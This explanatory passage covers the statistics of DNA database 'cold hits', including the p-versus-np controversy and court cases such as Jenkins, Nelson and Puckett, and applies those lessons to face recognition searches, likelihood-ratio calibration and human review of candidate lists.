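The 1996 committee defended its rule with an example about coins. Twenty fair coins all land heads about once in a million tries, so one such result is no sign of bias if somebody has repeated the experiment millions of times. Scientists correct for repeated testing because every coin may be fair. But somebody certainly left the DNA at a crime scene, so Donnelly and Friedman change the example. Someone drops one biased coin into a piggy bank full of fair ones. A tester takes out a handful, tosses each coin twenty times, and finds one that always lands heads. The ordinary results from the other coins make it slightly more likely that this is the biased one.

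### Two routes to the same odds

The two positions can be compared exactly. Let M be the number of people who could have left the DNA, including all n people in the database. Suppose that before any test each of them is equally likely to have left it, and that the search finds exactly one match.

Balding and Donnelly's hypothesis is that the matched man is the source. Before the DNA evidence, the odds of this are 1 to M − 1. If he is the source, he is certain to match, and the chance that the other n − 1 people in the database all fail to match is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If he is not, the source must be outside the database, because anyone else in it would have matched. A share (M − n)/(M − 1) of the other people are outside. In that case he matches by coincidence with probability p, and the other n − 1 again fail to match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

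likelihood ratio = (1/p) × (M − 1)/(M − n)

The first factor is the ratio for a suspect tested alone. The second is slightly above 1, and represents the people whom the search has ruled out. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence:

1/(M − 1) × (1/p) × (M − 1)/(M − n) = 1/((M − n)p)

Stockmarr's hypothesis is that the source is somewhere in the database. Its prior odds are n to M − n, which are far higher, and its likelihood ratio is 1/(np). Multiplying these gives

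n/(M − n) × 1/(np) = 1/((M − n)p)

The results agree because only one person in the database matched, so the source can be in the database only if that person is the source. The two hypotheses are therefore equivalent. Donnelly and Friedman acknowledge this, and say that the council's approach uses too high a prior probability and offsets it with too small a likelihood ratio.

With p at one in a million, n at 300,000 and M at 20 million, the figures are:

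| | The matched man is the source | The source is in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the search | 1 to 20 million | 1 to 66 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,015,000 | 3.3 |
| Odds after the search | 1 to 19.7 | 1 to 19.7 |

Odds of 1 to 19.7 are a probability of about 5%. It is this low because 19.7 million people remain untested, and on average about 20 of them have the same profile. The search strengthens the match by only 1.5%, raising the ratio from 1,000,000 to 1,015,000.

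Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the police run this search for 10,000 crimes, and the source is in the database for 150 of them, or 1.5%. In 111 of those cases the search finds only him, and in the other 39 it also finds at least one other person by coincidence. In the 9,850 cases where the source is not in the database, about 2,190 searches find exactly one person, always the wrong person. In total, about 2,300 searches produce a single match, and 111 of those matches, or about 5%, are right. This is the same calculation as precision for face searches, with a base rate of 1.5%.

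Each likelihood ratio is valid only with its own prior odds. Suppose an expert tells jurors that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, and they apply it to the odds that this particular man left the DNA. They move from 1 in 20 million to about 1 in 6 million, when the match should have brought them to about 1 in 21. Donnelly and Friedman consider this the main practical harm of the 1996 rule, because jurors think about the defendant and not about the database. It is just as bad to make the opposite mistake and multiply the odds that the source is in the database by 1/p, which gives odds of about 15,000 to 1 that the defendant is the source.

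A smaller p makes the choice of ratio much less important:

| p | np | Untested people expected to match, (M − n)p | Probability that the matched man is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.3 | 19.7 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.003 | 0.2 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000003 | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

If p is one in a trillion, a jury could hear p or np and reach the same conclusion, since coincidence is very unlikely on either figure. The dispute stops mattering when (M − n)p is far below 1, as it easily is for a full modern profile. Weir calculated that two unrelated people match at 13 loci about twice in 100 trillion comparisons. The dispute still matters for old or degraded samples that yield only part of a profile, and for mixtures that many people's profiles would fit.

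### What each number tells a court

The quantity p is the chance that a particular unrelated person would match if he had not left the DNA. If the source were not in the database, a search would find np people by coincidence, on average. The expected number of untested people who would match is (M − n)p, and this determines how likely the matched man is to be the source.

The FBI's DNA Advisory Board distinguished the first two questions when it endorsed the 1996 rule in 2000. Kaye and Sensabaugh quote its explanation that p measures how rare the profile is, that np measures the chance of finding that profile in the database, and that the answers should obviously differ. np is of little use to a jury considering one defendant, but an agency deciding whether to run thousands of searches with partial profiles needs it, because it shows how many innocent people the searches will bring to police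 attention.

Reading p as the chance that the defendant is innocent is called the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits it by saying, "Only one person in a million would match, so there is only one chance in a million that somebody else left this DNA." In the example, the chance that somebody else left it is 95%. The prosecutor has confused the chance that the man would match if he were not the source with the chance that he is not the source, given that he matches. These can be very different. The pope is certain to be Catholic, but the chance that a Catholic is the pope is less than one in a billion. Lawyers and statisticians also call this error transposing the conditional, the term used in *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence in the Administration of Criminal Justice*, a guide for people who work in criminal courts.

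People can misread np in the same way. The 1996 rule raises the figure from one in a million to 0.3 by multiplying by n. A juror who takes 0.3 to mean a 30% chance that the match is wrong will be far too confident in the match, because the true chance in this example is 95%. As long as the database holds fewer than half of the possible sources, np is smaller than (M − n)p, the expected number of untested people who would match. Multiplying by n therefore makes the match sound weaker but does not reliably protect a defendant.

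The match reduces the possible sources from 20 million people to about 21, and a modest amount of other evidence could then identify the source. A defence lawyer would therefore be making the opposite mistake by calling the match worthless because about 20 other people are likely to have the profile.

If a search finds two people, the hypothesis that the source is in the database is not equivalent to the hypothesis that a particular one of them is the source. Suppose identical twins are both in the database and both match a full modern profile. The source is then almost certainly in the database, but without other evidence each twin has only about a 50% chance of being the source.

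### People with records, and other evidence

The 5% depends on the assumption that a person in the database is no more likely than anybody else to have left the DNA. Police build databases of past offenders because they expect some of them to offend again, so the assumption usually understates the chance that the matched man is the source. Donnelly and Friedman correct for this with a multiplier, m, which is how many times more likely a person in the database is to be the source than a person outside it. The odds that the matched man is the source are then m/((M − n)p). If m is 20, the man in the example is about as likely as not to be the source.

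Stockmarr's ratio is convenient because a police force can estimate the prior odds from its solved cases, by counting how often the offender was already in the database. If the offender was there in half of those cases, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying by 3.3 gives odds of 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. This corresponds to an m of about 66. The same match can therefore give a probability of 5% or 77%, depending on who is in the database. Solved cases may overstate how often offenders are in the database, because crimes by people with records are easier to solve.

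Kaye and Sensabaugh note that offender databases include people who could not have left the sample, such as those who were in prison at the time. Counting these people in the size of the database makes np too large. Ruling out a prisoner by DNA also adds nothing to the case against the matched man, because the prisoner could not have left the sample anyway.

Evidence about the matched man can matter more than any of these adjustments. In the original example, the odds that he was the source were 1 to 19.7. If he lives near the scene, and this makes him 100 times as likely to be the source as the average untested person, the odds become 100 to 19.7, a probability of 84%. An alibi that is ten times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty would then lower the probability to 34%.

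People feel that a database hit is weak evidence, even if they accept Balding and Donnelly's argument, because a man found by a search may have only the DNA against him. A man whom the police tested because a witness named him has the witness's evidence against him as well. Donnelly and Friedman calculate how suspicious the man named by the witness has to be, before his DNA test, for the whole case against him to be stronger. With the figures used here, he needs to be only 1.5% more likely than the average person to be the source, which almost any real evidence would exceed.

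Evidence that the police collect after a hit may also be less reliable than it looks. Investigators who already have a name, and witnesses who know that the DNA matched, may see ambiguous facts as confirmation. Balding and Donnelly argue that the order in which evidence is found makes no difference in itself. If two cases have the same eyewitness identification and the same DNA match, and neither piece of evidence influenced the other, a jury should give them the same weight whichever came first. In practice, the DNA match often influences later evidence, and a jury can take that into account without changing the DNA statistics.

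### How often a hit names the wrong person

A court wants to know about one match, while a police force or a legislature may want to know how often database hits are wrong. Song, Patil and colleagues (2009), in *Average Probability That a "Cold Hit" in a DNA Database Search Results*, estimated this by averaging over all the profiles that a crime sample might have. If everyone in the population is equally likely to be the source, the average probability that a search names the wrong person is

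(M − n) × average p

where average p is the chance that two people in the population have the same profile. This is the number of untested people expected to match, which also appears in the odds derived above. When it is very small, it is practically equal to the probability that the match is wrong. The average takes into account that common profiles turn up more often in crime samples, and that matches to them are more likely to be coincidences.

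Song and colleagues conclude that the chance of a wrong attribution is very small, even under conservative assumptions. Weir's figure for 13 loci implies that, with 19.7 million untested people, about one hit in 2.5 million would identify the wrong person. The result depends on the loci being independent, an assumption that Song and colleagues highlight.

Close relatives can easily raise the chance of a wrong attribution. Weir calculates that two full siblings match at all 13 loci about five times in a million. If the matched man has one brother who is not in the database and is as likely as any other untested person to be the source, the chance of a wrong attribution rises from one in 2.5 million to about one in 190,000. The brother adds about 13 times as much to that chance as 19.7 million strangers do. If the brother is an identical twin, he is certain to match, and the probability that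 the matched man is the source falls to 50%. The police can often resolve the doubt about a brother by testing him, and if he was already in the database, the search has tested him.

Laboratory error can matter even more. Both sides of the dispute leave it out of their calculations, but technicians sometimes swap or contaminate samples. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such an error produces a match with an innocent person in the database in one search in 1,000. With p at one in a trillion, n at 300,000 and M at 20 million, the chance of a coincidental match somewhere in the database is 3 in 10 million, so nearly all false matches come from errors. Multiplying the prior odds that the source is in the database, 1 to 66, by 1,000 gives odds of about 15 to 1, and the probability that the match is right falls from 99.998% to 94%. If half of all sources are enrolled, the probability is 99.9%.

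These results show that neither p nor an error rate can be read directly as the chance that a match is wrong. Donnelly and Friedman compare the problem to a lottery. An announcer may occasionally read out a wrong number, but a mistake is unlikely to produce any particular ticket, so the holder of the announced ticket still has good reason to think they won. Similarly, if an error occurs in one search in 1,000, it would still have to pick out this man among the 300,000 people in the database. The chance of that is about one in 300 million if everyone in the database is equally exposed to error. That is still more than 3,000 times the one-in-a-trillion chance of a coincidental match, so quoting only the smaller figure would greatly overstate the evidence.

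Donnelly and Friedman also expect fewer errors of this kind in a search than in many ordinary cases. Laboratories usually profile the crime sample and the database sample at different times, and often in different places, so one is less likely to contaminate the other. Testing a new sample from the suspect would reveal whether the database profile had been stored under the wrong name. If his DNA had got into the crime sample at the laboratory, a new sample from him would not reveal the error, and the laboratory would have to repeat the test on untouched material from the scene.

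### Attempts to settle the dispute

The argument continued after both sides had published their calculations. Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, argued that Stockmarr and the 1996 report were wrong and that their views conflicted with those of many statisticians in the field. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* examines why two approaches that both use likelihood ratios reach opposite conclusions, and compares the problem with one in which a crime leaves two stains. Storvik and Egeland (2006), in *The DNA database search controversy revisited*, tried to reconcile the two schools of statistics. They noted that most experts preferred Balding and Donnelly's likelihood ratio to the np rule.

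In 2012, Biedermann and colleagues built the argument into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that update the probability of each hypothesis as a user enters evidence. The probability that the matched suspect is the source rises as the user excludes other members of the database. The researchers also reported that some professional bodies still gave advice that differed from the prevailing view.

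The mathematical dispute is now largely settled. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of the manual that American judges use for scientific evidence, quotes a 2021 assessment that the controversy "has been solved" from a mathematical point of view. The dominant position in the journals is that protecting the defendant does not require multiplying p, the random-match probability, by n, the number of profiles in the database. Kaye finds less agreement about whether experts should present p, np or some combination of them, and in which cases.

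Donnelly and Friedman proposed that the expert give the jury p and then, if it would help, add that the laboratory compared the crime sample with a stated number of other people and found no match. Jurors would then learn what the search contributed without having to adjust anything. But the testimony may also reveal that the defendant was in a police database, which suggests that he has a criminal record.

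American laboratories still have no common rule for database searches. SWGDAM (2025), a working group that writes guidelines for forensic DNA laboratories, recommends how to report likelihood ratios when a laboratory compares a crime sample directly with a known person's sample, but its guidelines do not apply to likelihood ratios calculated for database searches.

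## How did courts treat DNA database hits, and what carries over to faces?

American judges ruled on database hits while statisticians were still arguing about them. They let juries hear the random match probability, reasoning that a search does not change how rare a profile is. In the two leading cases the laboratories had full DNA profiles, so every figure the experts proposed was extremely small. John Puckett's trial was a harder test of this reasoning because he matched on less than half a profile.

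### Jenkins and Nelson

In June 1999, police in Washington, D.C., found Dennis Dolinger stabbed to death in his basement. Stephen Watson used Dolinger's credit card within a day, and the police arrested him for the murder, according to the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' opinion in *United States v. Jenkins* (2005). But the killer had bled in the house, and the blood was not Watson's. Virginia's laboratory then compared the killer's DNA profile with those of 101,905 offenders. Virginia had recorded only eight of the 13 loci that the FBI tested, and one man, Raymond Jenkins, matched at all eight. The police took a blood sample from him, and it matched at all 13.

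The prosecution wanted to tell the jury that about one African American in 26 quintillion (26 followed by 18 zeros) would have this profile. Jenkins asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence, without proposing a different figure. Under the Frye test, Washington's courts admitted a new scientific method only if scientists in the field generally accepted it. Jenkins argued that experts were still debating how to present a database hit, so no method passed the test. The trial judge agreed, and would have allowed only statistics for the five loci that Virginia had not searched, as the National Research Council recommended in 1992. The government appealed.

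The appeal judges reversed the decision because they found that the experts agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about which question mattered. The random match probability (p), p multiplied by the size of the database (np), and Balding and Donnelly's calculation are answers to different questions. Jenkins's own expert accepted that a search does not change how rare a profile is. The choice between the figures was therefore a matter of relevance, which a trial judge can decide without waiting for scientists to agree.

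The court held that p is always relevant, saw no reason to exclude np, and expressed no opinion on Balding and Donnelly's calculation. The government had offered to present np if the judge asked, but worried that explaining the figure would reveal that Jenkins was in an offender database. The court also wrote that a profile's rarity best expresses how likely the suspect is to be the source, which comes close to the prosecutor's fallacy. The wording did no harm here because even np was about one in 255 trillion.

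The Supreme Court of California reached the same result in 2008 in *People v. Nelson*, which concerned the 1976 murder of Ollie George, a 19-year-old student. A search of about 184,000 profiles led to Dennis Nelson, and new swabs from him matched the crime samples at 15 loci. The jury heard that one unrelated person in 930 sextillion would match, in the population group most favourable to Nelson. He argued that this figure applies to somebody picked at random, whereas the police had picked him because he matched.

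The court replied, quoting a legal treatise, that "the database is not on trial. Only the defendant is." It also noted that detectives had interviewed Nelson in 1976, after a witness reported Nelson's car as the one in which he had seen George. If they had been able to test Nelson's DNA then, nobody would have objected to p. This argument is sound, and it shows that the match was not the only evidence against him. His lawyers did not deny that the semen was his, but said that he and George had had consensual sex before she disappeared. The jury still had to decide whether to believe that account, which it could not do from a DNA statistic.

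Some statisticians had already objected to the slogan about the database that a lower California court used in an earlier case, *People v. Johnson*. *Guilt by the Numbers* (Humes, 2009) reports that 25 of them wrote to the state's supreme court that a jury's assessment "must" take the search "into account". But that principle does not settle which figure a judge should use, since the two camps of statisticians adjust the weight of the match in opposite directions. In a footnote, the Nelson opinion allowed that np might also help a jury in a case with a large database and shorter odds.

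### One in 1.1 million, or one in three

A San Francisco jury had convicted Puckett in such a case four months earlier. The victim, Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, was sexually assaulted and killed in her apartment in 1972. More than 30 years later, the police laboratory recovered part of a DNA profile from a slide of sperm. According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), the laboratory could read only five and a half loci and relied on inconclusive readings at two others to reach the seven that California required for a search.

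*DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, 2008) reports that the search, run in 2004, covered 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals and returned only Puckett. He had pleaded guilty in 1977 to two rapes and a sexual assault. No other physical evidence linked him to the murder, and none of the 26 fingerprints from the apartment were his.

The prosecution's expert told the jury that one random person in 1.1 million would match. Puckett's lawyer, Bicka Barlow, who had obtained the Arizona search results, wanted the jury to hear a figure of one in three, which is 338,000 divided by 1.1 million. The judge called that figure "essentially irrelevant" and also barred her from saying that a database search had found Puckett. Humes notes that both figures were accurate answers to different questions. The prosecutor, David Merin, gave the jury another figure, which applied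 to a third question.

| Figure | Question it answers | Did the jury hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.1 million | How often would an unrelated person match? | Yes |
| About 1 in 3 | How many coincidental matches would the search produce on average, if the killer was not in the database? | No |
| 8 or 9 men | How many men in California in 1972 would match? | Yes |

The one-in-three figure is np, which is not the chance that a match is wrong, although Washington Monthly calls it the "actual chance of a false match". One juror later said that hearing the figure would have changed "a lot of things".

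Merin's figure was closer to what the jury needed. California had about nine million male residents in 1972, so about eight men besides Puckett would be expected to match. If every man was equally likely to be the killer before the DNA was considered, the probability that it was Puckett was about 11% based on the DNA alone. Merin presented the small number of possible men as proof that the evidence pointed to Puckett, but it also meant that the case depended on everything else the jury knew about him.

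The jury heard from the three women the defendant had attacked in the 1970s. If their evidence made him 100 times as likely as the average man to be the killer, the odds that he was the killer would be 100 to 8, a probability of 93%. If it made him only 20 times as likely, the probability would be 71%. These multipliers are invented, but they show how much the case depended on evidence other than the DNA match.

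The jury did not hear about Robert Baker, the main suspect in 1972. Baker had escaped from a mental hospital, fit the description Sylvester's landlady gave, and had sexually assaulted another woman four blocks away two weeks earlier. Police found blood of Sylvester's type on a parking ticket in his van. Suppose the jurors had thought, before hearing the DNA evidence, that Baker was as likely to be the killer as all other men in the state combined. That would double the combined weight of the alternatives to Puckett and lower his probability from 93% to 86%, or from 71% to 56%. A DNA test could have ruled Baker out or shown that he matched too, but he had died in 1978 and the ticket had gone missing.

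During deliberations, the jurors asked how Puckett had become a person of interest. The judge refused to tell them, although they could easily have assumed that police had other evidence against him. The usual reason for not mentioning a database search is that it reveals a criminal record, but that hardly applied here because the jury had already heard about his convictions. According to Humes, the judge later asked the lawyers to agree on a statement giving jurors the one-in-three figure, but they could not agree on the wording. The jury convicted Puckett, who received a life sentence and appealed.

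### What a new sample can catch

Testing a new sample from the suspect is the standard reply to doubts about a database hit, but it exposes a coincidence only if the test covers loci not already compared. Puckett volunteered a new sample, and it matched. The laboratory could not test more loci because it had used up the crime sample, which had no other readable loci.

In March 2000, a British minister told Parliament that police took a further sample before using a database match as evidence, and that the Home Secretary had received no reports of inaccurate matches (Hansard, *DNA Database*). Yet in 1999 police had charged Raymond Easton, a 49-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, with a burglary 175 miles away, The Justice Gap reports.

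According to Scoop's *UK DNA Mismatch*, the police searched a database of 666,000 people and found a match at six loci. The authorities put the chance of a random match at one in 37 million. Easton had an alibi, so the police asked for a test at ten loci, and the additional loci showed that the DNA was not his.

A match like Easton's was to be expected. At one in 37 million, searching for 10,000 people who were not in the database would produce about 180 coincidental matches. According to Hansard (2008), a later Home Secretary said that different people had been found to share the same six-locus profile, and that Britain therefore changed to a test with more loci in 1999. At the one-in-a-billion rate given for ten loci, the same 10,000 searches would produce about seven coincidental matches.

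The second test worked because it used new loci. If these varied as much as the American loci in Brenner's calculation, a stranger who matched at the first six loci would match at the four new ones about one time in 35,000. New loci are much worse at ruling out relatives. Weir's figure for full siblings implies that they match at an average locus about 39% of the time, so a brother who matched at six loci would match at four more about one time in 43.

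Jenkins's blood sample strongly confirmed the match because it also matched at five loci that Virginia had not searched. But in Easton's case an alibi prompted the further test, and many innocent people cannot prove where they were on a particular night. Washington Monthly describes another false match, in Chicago in 2004. Skin cells from a burglary matched Diane Myers at six loci, but she had been in jail when the burglary happened.

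Even testing more loci cannot reveal contamination, because the DNA in the contaminated sample really is the suspect's. Thompson (2012) criticises appeal courts for repeating promoters' claims that a DNA test gives either the right result or none. The case of Adam Scott shows that this is wrong. In October 2011, a British laboratory reused a plastic tray that held traces of his DNA, which got into a sample from a woman who had been raped in Manchester. Police charged Scott, although he said he had never been to Manchester.

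Kaye (2012) reports in *Have DNA Databases Produced False Convictions?* that detectives dropped the case after realising that Scott had been in prison 300 miles away. The Justice Gap instead credits phone records that placed him in his home town. In both accounts, his location cleared him, which no new sample from him could have done. A UK government report found that laboratory staff had noticed somebody reusing trays in another batch on 11 October, but had not checked the batches from a few days earlier.

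In Scott's case, a test of untouched material from the victim's clothing could have exposed the error. Farah Jama, a teenager in Melbourne, had no similar safeguard. Jeremy Gans explains in a comment on Kaye's article that a swab from a woman found unconscious in a nightclub matched Jama's profile, which police had kept after another woman withdrew an allegation against him. Both women had attended the same crisis centre one day apart, and his DNA almost certainly passed from the first woman to the second woman's swab there. A jury convicted him in 2008 despite his family's alibi evidence, and he spent about a year in prison. Repeating the laboratory's work would have given the same wrong answer because the swab was contaminated before the laboratory received it.

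A new sample catches labelling errors. In Las Vegas in 2001, a technician swapped Dwayne Jackson's DNA sample with his cousin's. Jackson pleaded guilty to a crime he had not committed and spent four years in prison. A new sample from him would have revealed the mistake, although his case did not begin with a database hit.

| Error | New sample, same loci | New sample, new loci | New test of untouched crime material | Example |
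|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect's profile under the wrong name | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Jackson |
| Coincidental match | Misses it | Usually catches it | Misses it, unless it uses new loci | Easton |
| Contamination in the laboratory | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Scott |
| Contamination before the laboratory | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Jama |

### Which parts of the comparison work for faces?

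A face search, like a DNA search, requires counting the other people who could match. Suppose police search for a face from a street camera in a database of one million people, and one person scores above the threshold. Five million people, including everyone in the database, could be the offender, and the false match rate for images of this quality is one in a million. About four of the four million people outside the database would also score above the threshold. If everyone is equally likely to be the offender and the software never misses the right person, the match has a 20% chance of being correct.

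Ruling out other people in the database strengthens the case against the person who matched, but a low face score rules someone out less reliably than a DNA mismatch does. If the software misses 40% of enrolled people in images like this one, the offender may be somebody in the database who scored below the threshold. Allowing for such misses lowers the chance that the match is correct to about 12%. A court also needs to know how many people the software compared, because the search can exclude only those people. In Nelson's case, the record did not show whether the search covered the whole DNA database or stopped when it found him.

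Independent evidence is at least as important for face matches as for DNA hits, but harder to find. A DNA profile shows little about what someone looks like, so Puckett's resemblance to the man the landlady saw, a white man of medium height, added some evidence against him, though not much. A face search selects people because they look like the offender, so a match with a witness's description adds little, since a lookalike would probably fit it too. Phone records, an alibi or stolen goods are better evidence because they do not depend on appearance.

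Courts had an accepted random match probability for DNA, based on published tables of how common each genetic variant is. No such table exists for faces. A DNA probability applies to the particular profile in the case, but an FMR is an average over many pairs of people, so an ordinary-looking face may have far more lookalikes than the FMR implies. The reasoning in Jenkins would not settle a dispute about a face match, because the experts could disagree about the match probability.

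The numbers in a face template all come from one picture and one network, so an examiner cannot treat them as independent markers, the way DNA analysts treat loci. A second algorithm is not equivalent to a second set of loci either. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight face recognition systems for the Netherlands Forensic Institute. All seven systems with complete results erred in the same direction for 15 of 18 ancestry groups. If two systems tend to confuse the same kinds of people, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests.

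The largest difference is that a new photograph of an innocent suspect can't clear him the way testing four more loci cleared Easton. It will show the same face, and probably the same resemblance to the offender. A sharper image of the offender might reveal a difference, if one exists. Otherwise, investigators need another kind of evidence, such as fingerprints or DNA.

### Can a face score become a likelihood ratio?

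Forensic scientists have tried to give face comparisons a number that courts can use as they use a DNA statistic. To do this, a laboratory measures how often a given similarity score occurs. The likelihood ratio is

probability of this score if the photographs show the same person / probability of this score if they show different people

If 2% of same-person pairs and 0.002% of different-person pairs score within a narrow range around the score in the case, the likelihood ratio is 1,000.

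A laboratory first collects many pairs of photographs whose identities it knows and computes their scores. It then fits a curve that converts scores into likelihood ratios, a step called calibration. A common method, logistic regression, makes the logarithm of the ratio a straight line:

log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score

If a were −4 and b were 10, a score of 0.4 would give a ratio of 1, which favours neither side, and a score of 0.7 would give 1,000. The laboratory also sets upper and lower limits on the ratio, because it cannot tell from a small collection of photographs how rare an extreme score is. It has to test the method on people whose photographs it did not use to fit the curve.

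The curve depends on those photographs, so a calibration based on passport photographs may give a badly wrong ratio for a dim camera image. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) uses simulations in which the true ratios are known to test whether ratios based on scores agree with them. For a face, the two could differ because a score measures how similar two photographs are, not whether their shared features are common or rare.

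Few face collections have many people from every group photographed under realistic conditions. SCface, a set of real surveillance images, has only 130 people, most of them Croatian. Geradts therefore generated 4,991 artificial people and made passport photographs, everyday scenes, poor camera stills and simulated video of them, which gave a total of 689,484 comparisons.

With one calibration for everybody, the ratios were too high for some groups and too low for others. Averaged over seven systems, the most affected groups differed more than fivefold. If the calibration was right for the average group, a reported ratio of 1,000 should have been about 470 for Indonesian faces and 2,600 for Northern European faces. An overall accuracy score does not show these errors. Calibrating each group separately did not improve overall accuracy in the test, and it would require the laboratory to know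 the suspect's group.

Artificial faces may exaggerate these differences, because the image generator made people in some groups too alike. Geradts therefore checked the results on two collections of real photographs. White people's ratios were again too low and Indian people's too high, but the size of the error is less well established than its direction. The most affected groups differed by a factor of 6 to 15 in one collection and about 2 in the other, which had better photographs.

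The method also showed promise on SCface, where a calibration built from artificial camera stills worked almost as well as one built from SCface itself. About 0.5% of pairs gave misleading ratios with either. This result depended on first adjusting the scores with a reference set of 600 artificial faces. Geradts chose this combination after comparing several, so it needs testing on other surveillance images. With a different adjustment, which had reduced the differences between groups, 4% to 7% of different-person pairs in SCface had a ratio above 1, wrongly favouring a match.

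Lookalikes are a greater problem after a database search because the search is designed to find the people who most resemble the probe. Among pairs of artificial lookalikes, 7% to 9% received a ratio above 100 even though each pair showed two different people. Real lookalikes may receive such high ratios less often, but a calibration based on randomly chosen pairs will include very few of them.

Even a correct likelihood ratio of 1,000 leaves a weak case if the search is the only evidence. With five million equally likely offenders, it raises the odds that the match is right from one in five million to one in 5,000. The ratio would have to be five million for the match to be as likely right as wrong. DNA analysts reach such figures by multiplying the ratios from separate loci, whereas a face laboratory would need enough comparable photographs to show that strangers score so high only about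 once in several million pairs.

Face scores already appear in forensic casework as likelihood ratios, and Geradts reports that this is becoming more common. The study cites no court ruling accepting or rejecting such a ratio, and their use in casework does not show that courts have approved them. Under the Frye test, a judge would have to ask whether scientists generally accept the method for calculating the ratio. A defendant could also ask whether the laboratory had tested the method on images as poor as the one in the case and on people from the defendant's demographic group.

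## Can a second check catch a false match?

Police forces and ministries often answer worries about false matches by pointing out that a person checks the software's results, as the Home Office did when it defended the British police's lower threshold. This is a good answer if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. If the software returns a stranger in 2% of non-mated searches, and the reviewer wrongly accepts one in 100 of those strangers, only one non-mated search in 5,000 ends in a false identification.

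However, the rate of one in 100 would have to hold for the strangers the reviewer sees. A search returns the few people among thousands or millions who look most like the probe, and these are also the hardest for a person to reject. If the reviewer accepts 30 in 100 of them, about one non-mated search in 170 ends in a false identification, 30 times as many as if the reviewer accepted one in 100.

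### People reviewing candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people check real search results. They copied the routine that Australian passport officers use to catch people who apply under a second name. Software from Cognitec, the company whose algorithm British police use, searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar people. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with the applicant's own earlier passport photograph. Participants had to pick out the applicant's photograph or say that it wasn't there.

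In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and young adults, and 39% for children. The second experiment compared three groups, who had 18 seconds for each list:

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
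| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Somebody who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%, because half of the lists did not contain the applicant. The passport officers checked about 60 lists on an average working day but did no better than untrained people. Officers with decades in the job were no more accurate than recent recruits. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so which reviewers an agency chooses matters more than how long they have done the job.

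The examiners did better because they picked fewer strangers. They missed the right person as often as the other groups did. The 69% is a rough estimate because there were only seven examiners, and the experiment can't show whether training or natural ability made them better.

An earlier study had found an error rate of only 30% with untrained people and lists of ten photographs. Its photographs of each person were taken on the same day, whereas the adults' passport photographs were taken almost ten years apart. Ageing explains why participants overlooked the right person, but not why they also did badly on lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a million faces finds strangers who are easier to confuse with the right person than those researchers choose from a small collection. Consistent with this, participants did slightly better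 with non-white applicants (52%) than with white ones (48%), perhaps because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so a search for a white applicant finds closer lookalikes.

In real passport work, hardly any list contains a fraud. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent application in 400. Suppose an examiner is right on 70% of lists, whether or not they contain a fraud. In 4,000 lists, the examiner would catch seven of the ten frauds and wrongly pick somebody in nearly 1,200 other lists. Examiners who know that frauds are rare would probably pick far fewer people, but they would then miss more frauds too.

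### Longer lists and better algorithms

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more strangers to reject. If a reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each stranger, the chance of accepting at least one is 18% for a list of ten, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. The true increase should be smaller, because strangers further down the list look less like the probe.

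Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 images led to more false alarms and fewer correct picks than shorter lists. Reviewers also took longer and felt less sure of their answers. Both experienced reviewers and beginners showed these effects. People who answered correctly usually did so quickly, while those who had not found a match after searching the list tended to guess, often wrongly. An agency should therefore be wary of a match that a reviewer makes only after a long search through many candidates.

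Better algorithms also make the reviewer's task harder. In an experiment that Argueta and colleagues summarise, Clothier and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers lists of candidates from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, reviewers picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and rejected the list less often when the person was missing. Better algorithms return strangers whose faces really are alike, while an old one may return a stranger because the lighting is similar, a mistake that a person can easily spot.

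Replacing an old algorithm still makes sense, because a new one finds the right person far more often and works better with a high threshold. But the strangers who score above that threshold are the ones a reviewer is most likely to accept as matches.

Software also makes more mistakes when the wrong faces closely resemble the right one. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), Norman, Agarwal and Farid tested FaceNet, an older face recognition network, on sets of six computer-generated faces, one of which showed the person in the probe image. It chose correctly 75.5% of the time when the other five were the most similar faces in a collection of 8,000 people, and 94.9% of the time when they were less similar. An accuracy figure for a human or software reviewer is of little use unless the reviewer was tested on lookalikes as close as those a real search returns.

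### The best case for expert review

A 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues gives the strongest evidence that experts can do this work well. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. The team deliberately chose very difficult pairs, according to UNSW (2018), the Australian university where one of the researchers works. Forensic facial examiners did best as a group, well ahead of 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports an error rate below 10% for the professionals and above 30% for the students. The best of four algorithms, all developed between 2015 and 2017, was about as accurate as the best people. Combining one examiner's ratings with this algorithm's produced perfect accuracy on the test.

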